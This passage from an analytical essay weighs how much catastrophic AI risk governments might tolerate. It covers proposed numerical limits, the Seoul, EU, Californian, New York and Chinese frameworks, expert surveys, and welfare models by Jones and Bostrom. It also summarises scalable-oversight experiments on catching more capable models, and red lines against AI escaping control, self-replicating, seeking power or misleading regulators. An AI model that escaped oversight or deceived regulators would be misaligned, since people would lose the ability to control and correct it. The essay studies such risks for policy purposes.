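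Kent then added future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction today would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the number of people who would die at once, so the limit falls to about 10⁻²² a year. Kent called this step controversial and the calculation crude. His first limit, before he added future generations, comes from dividing by N, as in the Dutch and British accident rules, and the result is similar.

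He considered several objections. One is that his calculation ignores benefits. He granted this in part, since a collider might lead to discoveries that save many lives. But benefits can only show that a risk is worth taking, and the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible. Another objection is that nobody could live by such strict limits. He replied that people should try to meet them before declaring them impossible. A third is that a new risk matters little if it is smaller than natural risks. The largest natural extinction risk that scientists can estimate reasonably well is the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 million a year.

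The objection about benefits is much stronger for AI than it was for the collider, which promised knowledge of basic physics and little else in the near term. The evidence about risk is also weaker. Collisions like the collider's have occurred countless times in nature, and the Moon's survival puts an upper bound on their danger. Advanced AI has no natural equivalent from which to derive such a bound. Kent's advice on procedure carries over best. He wanted people to agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposed a hazardous experiment, with experts who had no stake in the project taking part.

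### Numbers proposed for AI

#### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and his co-authors, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than people, escapes human control. The paper gives Compton's figure as 3 in 100,000, although it calls the story apocryphal.

The research behind the term is about a plan for controlling systems that are smarter than their overseers. A trusted system supervises one slightly stronger than itself, which then supervises a stronger one, and so on. To estimate how often this might work, Tegmark and his co-authors had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a more capable opponent. They scored the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. With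 an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability and the best number of supervision steps, they estimated that oversight would succeed between 9.4% of the time, in a wargame, and 51.7%, in a debate. The debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

The games are too simple for these failure rates to be estimates of the real risk, and the paper presents them as a first step. More realistic tests might supply such an estimate. The paper also shows why a single probability is not enough. If a failure could happen once in every period τ, and each has probability p, then the chance of still being in control after time t is

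P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each trial carries a 10% chance of losing control and one is run each year, the chance of having lost control reaches 50% after about six and a half years. At Compton's reported figure of three in a million, that would take about 231,000 years with one trial a year, but only about 630 years with one a day.

The Compton constant would be an estimate of risk if anyone could calculate it, but it would not set a limit. A government that knew its value would still have to decide how high a value should stop a developer. In his own decision, Compton reportedly compared an estimate of just below three in a million with a limit of three in a million, but people who retell the story often confuse the two.

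#### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed a limit in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

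The nuclear safety figure Russell starts from is doubtful. He repeated it in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that nuclear plants in Europe must keep the risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Another account of his argument, Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, puts the accepted risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million. If Russell had kept the same ratio but started from the American core-damage limit of 1 in 10,000, his proposed limit on extinction risk would be 1,000 times looser.

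His estimates of how far AI exceeds the limit vary too. One is 100,000 to a million times, which implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. In New Delhi he put the gap at "a factor of 10 to 50 million", which fits a 10% to 50% chance of extinction and a limit of 1 in 100 million. The larger gap seems to rest on AI executives' and engineers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Those are usually chances that it ever happens, while his limit is for a single year. Converted to annual risks, they would still exceed the limit, because a 10% chance of extinction would stay within 1 in 100 million a year only if spread over about 10 million years.

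The step from a limit for meltdowns to one for extinction is the least explained part of the argument. Russell makes the limit 10 to 100 times stricter, but extinction is far more than 100 times worse than any reactor accident. Koch's account suggests a second justification by comparing an AI risk of 1 in 100 million with the risk from an asteroid. On that reasoning, adding a danger to the world is acceptable if it is no bigger than one people already live with. Kent listed the same argument among the objections to his own, much stricter limit.

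With 8 billion people alive, Russell's range allows between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year. Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ allows one expected death in about 125,000 years. Their limits for the same outcome differ by a factor of at least a million, and neither man started from an estimate of the activity's benefits. If AI delivered even a fraction of the medical progress its supporters expect, 80 expected deaths a year would be a small loss by the standards governments apply to cars, which kill more than a million people annually. A government that gave full weight to future generations would reject that comparison.

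In January 2026 Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for human extinction would probably be zero. A certifier who applied that limit literally would have to refuse every system that posed any extinction risk. NDTV reported that on another occasion he asked governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence", which is easier to turn into a rule. The disasters he has described include attacks on financial markets, cyberattacks on communications and a small engineered pandemic, and governments could tolerate a different probability for each.

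### What governments and companies have adopted

No government has adopted a limit like Russell's or Kent's. Official texts on frontier AI mostly use words such as "intolerable" and "acceptable", and any numbers in them are usually thresholds for an outcome's severity rather than its probability.

#### The Seoul texts

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a system if it could not keep the system's risks below them. Companies may define their thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and seek input from trusted parties, including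 their home governments "as appropriate".

The promise not to proceed is the strongest part of the text, but it is only as strict as the threshold each company sets. Companies that will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and companies that will tolerate only 1 in a million can both keep the promise.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, issued their own statement. They agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They named abilities that could pose such risks, including helping non-state groups to acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They planned to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the joint statement from Paris contained no thresholds.

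#### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by following the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that the code treats loss of control as a separate systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

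Developers who sign the code must write down "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for each of these risks. They normally divide the risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may also include the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. They must leave a safety margin and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take further measures or hold the model back.

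This goes further than Seoul because a public authority, the EU's AI Office, receives the document and can challenge it. But the code does not set an acceptable probability for any outcome. Two developers could choose different tiers for the same danger, and the AI Office would have no official figure to compare them with. Over time, the office might establish a limit case by case, by accepting some criteria and rejecting others.

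#### California and New York

The two American state laws come closest to a numerical limit, with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also requires the harm to come from a single incident. It lists the ways a model might contribute: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of its developer or user.

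SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so a court might or might not decide that a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths qualifies. The definition determines which dangers large developers must cover in the safety frameworks they publish, but the law does not forbid developers from creating a catastrophic risk, however large. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the law also counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.

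A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The fines give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because prosecutors would find it easier to show that a company had breached a limit of 1 in 100,000 than that it had failed to keep risks at an "acceptable" level.

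New York nearly adopted a stronger limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with legislators omits the ban and follows California's definition and its emphasis on published frameworks. The dropped ban didn't specify a probability either, but courts have long experience interpreting "unreasonable" and could have developed a standard from it.

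#### Red and yellow lines in China

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its yellow lines are early warnings, and its red lines mark risks it treats as intolerable. A model below both is in the green zone and suitable for routine deployment. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer must suspend development or deployment. The laboratory tested recent models that summer and placed all of them in the green and yellow zones.

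The yellow line gives developers time to act before they reach the limit. Both lines depend mainly on test results and judgements about how a model could cause harm, and the framework assigns no agreed probability to either. The framework is also voluntary guidance, so crossing a red line has no legal consequence of its own.

#### Calls for international red lines

Scientists from China and the West proposed five red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces them. Under these red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, or take actions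 to "unduly increase its power and influence". None should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

Some of these limits are clearer than others. An engineer can check whether a system copied itself without permission. But "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave room for the disagreements about tolerance that a red line appears to avoid. For example, a chatbot that makes a textbook slightly easier to understand gives the reader some added ability, so somebody has to decide how much help is substantial.

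The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people signed it at the start. The organisers gave examples, but the signatories left the choice of red lines to governments, so the call itself contains no measurable limit.

Russell wants red lines because "safe" is hard to define for a general-purpose system. He told Handelsblatt that a safe aircraft does not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to, but that people can use AI in countless ways. He would forbid AI systems from copying themselves without permission, pretending to be human or advising terrorists on biological weapons, for example. In 2025 he also signed a letter against building superintelligence before it can be done safely. He explained that developers should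 go ahead only when the scientific community is convinced and the public broadly accepts the method. This limit is not numerical, and scientists and the public would have to judge when it had been met.

States that agree on red lines still have to decide how much risk to tolerate. A certifier can't test every situation, so approving a system means accepting some chance that it will copy itself or help a terrorist after release. If one state wants the certifier to be 99% sure this won't happen and another wants 99.9999%, they can agree to the same red line and disagree about almost every system.

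The adopted and proposed texts compare as follows.

| Text | What it limits | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | "Intolerable" risk, by whatever measure a company chooses | Each company |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Nothing measurable; names capabilities of concern | Governments, at a later date |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Mainly capability, with risk estimates optional | Each developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
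| California and New York laws | Severity only, as a trigger for duties | Legislators for severity; each developer for capability |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, 2025 | Mainly capability | The framework's two authors, and developers who adopt it |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2024 | Capability and behaviour, partly in undefined terms | Scientists drafted the lines; nobody has set the levels |
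| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Nothing measurable | Governments |

### How far companies state their risk tolerance

Most of these texts leave developers to set the acceptable level of risk, so the limits now in force are largely ones that companies wrote for themselves. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

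Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and thresholds often depended on terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance, but 75% on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The companies can therefore learn much less from one another about setting limits than about governance. The assessment suggests that methods for analysing frontier risk may still be in development.

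The SaferAI team argued that an explicit tolerance lets outsiders question it and see when a company loosens it. The team found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation, and that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. Companies often reserved the right to decide important matters later, using phrases such as "may consider" in passages about pausing development.

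The percentages need some caution because SaferAI based its criteria on a risk management scheme that its own team members had helped design, and the scoring involved judgement. It assessed companies' written promises, which may differ from what they do. A low score for risk tolerance could also reflect honesty, because a company that published a limit of 1 in 100,000 with no way to estimate its risk would have gained points without making anyone safer. The method that Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026 is one attempt to estimate such risks.

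### What experts want from thresholds

States would need experts to help draft and apply a common limit. The best evidence of what such experts think is the survey by Schuett and colleagues, a joint project of the OECD, researchers at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In autumn 2024, they invited 379 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the scores below are averages.

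The experts strongly supported harmonising thresholds internationally (1.14). Their highest priority was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They were less enthusiastic about expressing thresholds as numbers or numerical ranges (0.62), and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed. The last two preferences are somewhat in tension, because outsiders would struggle to verify compliance with a limit such as "severe". A capability threshold might satisfy both, since a test can be precise without anyone estimating a probability.

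Expert participants agreed that there should be a level above which risks are unacceptable (1.25), but rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). These answers are compatible if they want a separate limit for each kind of harm, such as deaths and economic damage, a proposal that scored 1.22. For risks between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable, they favoured the ALARP principle, under which risks are kept "as low as reasonably practicable".

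Participants' average response was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current methods for estimating risk. Participants were much more willing to require further scrutiny of a system that exceeded the threshold, with an average of 1.49. This difference matters for a treaty because a state that expects to gain from a system could accept endless further scrutiny more easily than a block on its deployment.

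The experts had no single favourite way of choosing the level. Using expert opinion, borrowing from other industries and weighing costs against benefits all scored about 0.6. They were neutral about basing a limit on the risks people accept in daily life (−0.02), although regulators partly derived the British nuclear limits this way. They opposed letting governments set thresholds alone (−0.42) and were far more opposed to letting companies do so (−1.43). They preferred panels that would include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected.

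Participants outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (0.70), while those inside it were neutral (−0.08). Company staff may have been more reluctant partly because deriving capability thresholds from a stated risk would reveal how much danger their company was prepared to tolerate. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, one person objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

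The survey is a poor guide to what states as a whole would accept. Among participants who gave their country, 31% lived in the United States, 16% in the United Kingdom and 14% in France, and the published breakdown does not show how many, if any, came from China. Most invitations went to the OECD's own network of experts, and China is not an OECD member. The questions may also have encouraged people to favour thresholds, because none directly addressed whether thresholds were a good idea. Experts who wanted international harmonisation did not specify a level, so "strongly agree" could have come both from someone who would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and from someone who would tolerate only 1 in a billion.

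## How much catastrophic risk would a state accept by its own reckoning?

Kent and Russell proposed limits on extinction risk without first considering the benefits of the risky activity. A government deciding whether to allow an AI system would probably start with those benefits. Economists would tell it to estimate its potential gains and losses and find the level of risk at which they balance.

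### The break-even rule

Suppose a system brings a state a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if it causes a catastrophe, both compared with doing without the system. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the state comes out ahead on average as long as (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. Rearranging gives the highest risk worth accepting:

p = B / (B + L)

The state breaks even at a 10% risk if the loss would be nine times the benefit, and at a 0.1% risk if the loss would be 999 times the benefit.

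The rule only works if B and L are in the same units. Suppose a government expects a system to add £100 billion to national income and fears a catastrophe that would kill a million of its citizens. If it values preventing a death at £1 million, as Britain's safety regulator did in 2001, the loss is £1 trillion and the limit is about 9%. A government that used £10 million per death would have a limit of about 1%, even if the two agreed on every fact.

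This conversion does not work for extinction. Values such as £1 million per death come from what people pay to avoid small risks, and nobody could compensate a population for its own extinction. Economists instead measure both growth and survival in terms of well-being.

### Jones's model

The best-known calculation of this kind is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines the conditions under which a society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it. The working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), sets out the model in full.

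A planner who wants the highest expected welfare chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that everybody dies. After T years the planner switches it off, and the survivors keep the level of consumption they have reached. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The planner then maximises

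survival × people × well-being = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c)

where N is the population, ρ is the discount rate, and u(c) is a person's yearly well-being at consumption c, with death counted as zero. N and ρ scale the total up or down without affecting the best choice of T.

One more year of AI raises everyone's consumption by g, and with probability δ it costs them everything. The planner should therefore continue as long as

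δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For small yearly risks this is the break-even rule, with g as the benefit and v as the loss.

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, this comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, a government using these figures should switch it on only if the yearly catastrophic risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

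As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra consumption does less for them, so at some point the planner stops. How soon depends on relative risk aversion, the number that describes how fast extra consumption loses its value. With current American consumption set at 1, the value of a year of life is

- 6 + ln c, if relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility)
- 7c − 1, if it is 2
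- 6.5c² − 0.5, if it is 3

All three formulas put the value of a year of life today at 6 times annual consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the planner stops when this value reaches g/δ = 10. Under logarithmic utility, ln c must rise from 0 to 4, so consumption must grow to about 55 times today's level. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

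If relative risk aversion is 2, the planner stops once consumption has risen only 57%, to 11/7 of its present level. This takes 4.5 years, and the planner accepts a 4.4% risk. If relative risk aversion is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2.4% risk. Jones reports the same risks, rounded to 33%, 4% and 2%.

The big drop between 1 and 2 comes from a ceiling on well-being. With relative risk aversion of 2, yearly well-being is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and could never exceed 7, however rich people became. A planner with that view could lose six units but gain at most one, and by the break-even rule would refuse any risk above 1 in 7, even for unlimited wealth. Under logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

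Jones calls the yearly risks in the example "completely made up" and does not claim to provide an exact answer. The calculation still helps show how much risk a government might accept under ordinary economic assumptions. Even the cautious planner accepts a 4.4% chance of killing 8 billion people, or about 350 million expected deaths, while Russell's proposed limit would allow at most 80 a year. The planner accepts so many because everyone who survives becomes permanently 57% richer and the model includes no other way to grow.

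### States with different inputs

A state with different beliefs or values would put different numbers into the model. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change from Jones's main case | Accepted risk, logarithmic utility | Accepted risk, relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 4.4% |
| A year of life is worth 4 years' consumption | 45% | 7.6% |
| A year of life is worth 8 years' consumption | 18% | 2.0% |
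| Yearly risk is 2%, or growth with AI is 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly risk is 0.5%, or growth with AI is 20% | 50% | 5.3% |

The zeros show how abruptly the answer can change. At a 2% yearly risk, g/δ is 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so the planner never switches the AI on. Two governments with identical values could therefore disagree. If one put the yearly chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 2%, the first could want decades of AI and the second a ban. I know of no field in which experts can tell such probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

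Differences in values can have the same effect. If both governments believed the yearly risk was 2%, but one valued a year of life at 4 and the other at 6, the first would run the AI for ten years under logarithmic utility and accept an 18% chance of extinction. The second would still accept no risk.

As the last row shows, a planner who thinks AI is safer accepts more total risk, because it becomes worth running AI for longer. Under logarithmic utility, the planner in this row would run it for 140 years, and the total risk accepted approaches 63% as the yearly risk approaches zero. With relative risk aversion of 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4%. An optimistic state might therefore accept a strict yearly limit but object to a limit on the total.

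Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption means more to them. Under logarithmic utility, a country with a tenth of American consumption would value a year of life at 3.7 years' consumption and accept a risk of 47%. But with relative risk aversion of 2, the value of life falls below zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which absurdly implies that their lives are not worth living. A poor country's government would have to measure how much its own citizens value their lives rather than extrapolate from a curve fitted to American data.

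The risk a state would accept also depends on how fast its economy would grow without AI. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model so that the economy also grows by 2% a year when the AI is off. In a version of Jones's main case with nearly logarithmic utility, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which cuts the accepted risk from about 31% to 14%. A country that is already growing quickly would have even less reason to accept the risk.

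In all these calculations, a society that avoids catastrophe can enjoy fast growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes instead that human decisions would slow the economy, so growth accelerates massively only if AI takes over, which also creates the risk of extinction. Under that assumption, a state that kept people in charge would avoid the danger but lose most of the benefit.

### Longer lives

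AI might also help people live longer. In a second model, Jones has the planner decide once and for all whether to adopt AI, at a single immediate risk of extinction. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

This is the break-even rule again. The loss is everything that society would have had without AI, and the benefit is how much AI improves on that.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. If relative risk aversion is 2, welfare per person is 325 units without AI and about 342 with 10% growth, so the acceptable risk is 4.9%. Infinite consumption, starting immediately, would raise welfare only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If AI instead brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, welfare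 rises to 458 and the planner accepts a risk of 29%.

Extra years of life have this effect because the ceiling on well-being does not limit their value. In this model, a second century of life is worth as much as the first, while doubling a fortune adds very little. A government's risk tolerance could therefore depend more on what it expects AI to do for medicine than for the economy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this idea much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once would lengthen the average life as long as

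(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of universal death below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He also allows for people valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. If the value of extra years diminishes at the rate he takes from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to about 93%.

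### The discount rate

It is natural to expect a patient government to be a cautious one. Whether it is depends largely on whose future it cares about.

A government that counts only people alive today would accept more catastrophic risk the less it discounts the future, because most of the extra years of life would come much later. With Bostrom's death rates and no change in the quality of life, the acceptable risk is 97% with no discounting, 61% at a discount rate of 1.5%, and 44% at 3%.

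Counting future generations can reverse this. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, while if AI only makes people richer, ordinary growth would eventually give them most of the same benefits. With relative risk aversion of 2, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones cuts the discount rate until the future counts almost as much as the present. It approaches zero as the remaining discounting disappears.

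But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and a patient planner counts all of those extra years. Part of the increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently. Jones gives a simpler example without this faster growth, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. A planner who does not discount the future would then accept a 50% chance of extinction.

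I think the 91% and 50% figures depend on making the planner choose between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If a state could wait a century and then adopt AI safely, it would give up longer lives for a few generations and secure them for all later ones. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work similarly concluded that, for someone who counts all possible future people equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction.

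### Waiting for safety

Most real decisions are about when to go ahead. A state that waits a year loses a year of benefits but may face a lower risk. The break-even rule then sets too loose a limit, because it compares going ahead now with never having the technology.

Bostrom works out the best waiting time for people now alive. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Without discounting, life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

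(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Applied to a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone, his formula gives these results.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waits are longest when safety research makes moderately slow progress. Waiting achieves little if research barely works, and people die in the meantime, while fast research soon finishes the job. The accepted risk falls steadily from top to bottom, as research becomes more effective, so a state's tolerance depends heavily on how well it believes safety research works, which is separate from how bold or cautious it is.

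Discounting usually lengthens the wait in these models because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a dangerous system and before they deploy it, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, typically for months or a few years. Tests help developers decide when to deploy, because they can wait longer if a system keeps failing. In his model, tests can distinguish terrible systems from passable ones but not a 10% risk from a 20% one, and he stresses that testing has little value unless decision-makers let the results change their plans.

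Other models disagree about how much waiting is worth. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. Houlden looks at a six-month pause that cuts the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30% a year. The pause improves welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the risk reduction is the larger of the two or the discount rate is low. His later results on the best length of pause contained a coding error. The August 2025 correction finds a pause worthwhile for some inputs where the original results had shown no pause.

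*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk and to delay development by no more than a year, about the time a rival would need to catch up. In the numerical scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of losing control of AI. If the developer first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then resumes, the risk can fall to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But this works only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured its productivity in such terms. At about half the assumed productivity, no policy could keep both promises. The scenario's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 8% is an illustration of how much delay might reduce the risk.

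A state can also pay for safety directly. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same value of $10 million per American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

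### What people want besides longer lives

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections, mostly to what it leaves out of the calculation. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides healthy years for themselves, ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Using the surgery comparison, he wrote that the analysis lets a social planner schedule the operation without asking the patient.

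Bostrom replied that he sees the perspective as only one part of a more complicated view, but thinks it is worth finding out what it implies. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. But he argued that governments behave more as if they served their current citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. A critic answered that governments plan many decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

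The critic's distinction seems right to me, and it can lower the acceptable risk substantially. Even modest concern for humanity's survival adds to L without adding to B. Suppose a living person's interests alone would justify a 44% risk, which means B is about 0.79 times L. If citizens cared about humanity's survival as much as about their own remaining lives, L would double and the limit would fall to 28%. If they cared ten times as much, L would be eleven times its original size and the limit would be about 7%.

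This adjustment assumes that they would not also value what superintelligence could do for later generations. Other commenters pointed out omitted factors that would lower the limit further. Some AI outcomes could be worse than death, such as a small group using obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify waiting longer.

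The statistician Olle Häggström objects to the lack of consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that an average person offered a thousand-year life would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. No poll settles what people would choose, and Häggström's guess might be wrong in countries where many people expect short or hard lives.

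A state's limit also depends on whether it considers extinction worse than the same expected number of deaths without extinction, and this could change the limit more than any plausible disagreement about growth rates. In both Jones's and Bostrom's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certainty that 10% of people die, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise and that this could justify stricter limits. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against giving extinction risk an extraordinary moral weight that ordinary risks lack.

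### Governments and deaths abroad

Jones's planner acts for everybody, but a real government has rivals. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a commentary that adapts his equations, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively about AI "a big if". If a government expects another state to build the same system anyway, it may conclude that refusing would not prevent the catastrophe. Since L counts only the harm that refusing would avoid, it then shrinks towards zero, and the break-even rule permits almost any risk.

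Governments also have to choose between citizens whose interests conflict, which a single national risk tolerance would hide. On Bostrom's assumptions, with a 3% discount rate, a person with 20 years left to live should accept a risk of up to 62%, and a person with 50 years left should accept up to 39%. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to gain from an earlier launch.

The most serious omission for an international agreement is harm to foreigners. Suppose a government values the benefits of a system as highly as saving a million of its citizens, and a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, 5 million of them in its own country. If the government counted every death equally, it could accept a risk of at most 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. If it counted only deaths at home, the limit would be 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. Even if it gave each foreign life a tenth of the weight of a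 domestic one, the limit would be about 6.5%.

Few governments would admit to valuing foreign lives at zero, but a government could do so without ever deciding to. Its finance ministry might leave out foreign deaths by following its usual rules for assessing domestic projects. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom observed that voters and governments "care relatively little" about people in other countries.

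Extinction is a partial exception, because the state's own people would all die too. In Jones's model the size of the population cancels out, so a government that ignored foreigners would accept the same risk as a planner for the whole world, provided that everyone shared equally in the growth. If growth were unequal, the answers would differ. Under logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, a host country whose economy grew by 10% a year would accept a cumulative risk of 33%, while a country that got only 5% growth from the same system would accept none.

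The same omission reduces what states would spend on safety. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if it paid to reduce a global extinction risk, about 96% of the people it protected would live elsewhere. If removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per American, it would still be worth trillions of dollars to the United States alone. A country of five million people, using the same value of life, could justify spending only about a seventieth as much, although the work would protect the same 8 billion people.

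## How far apart are states in practice?

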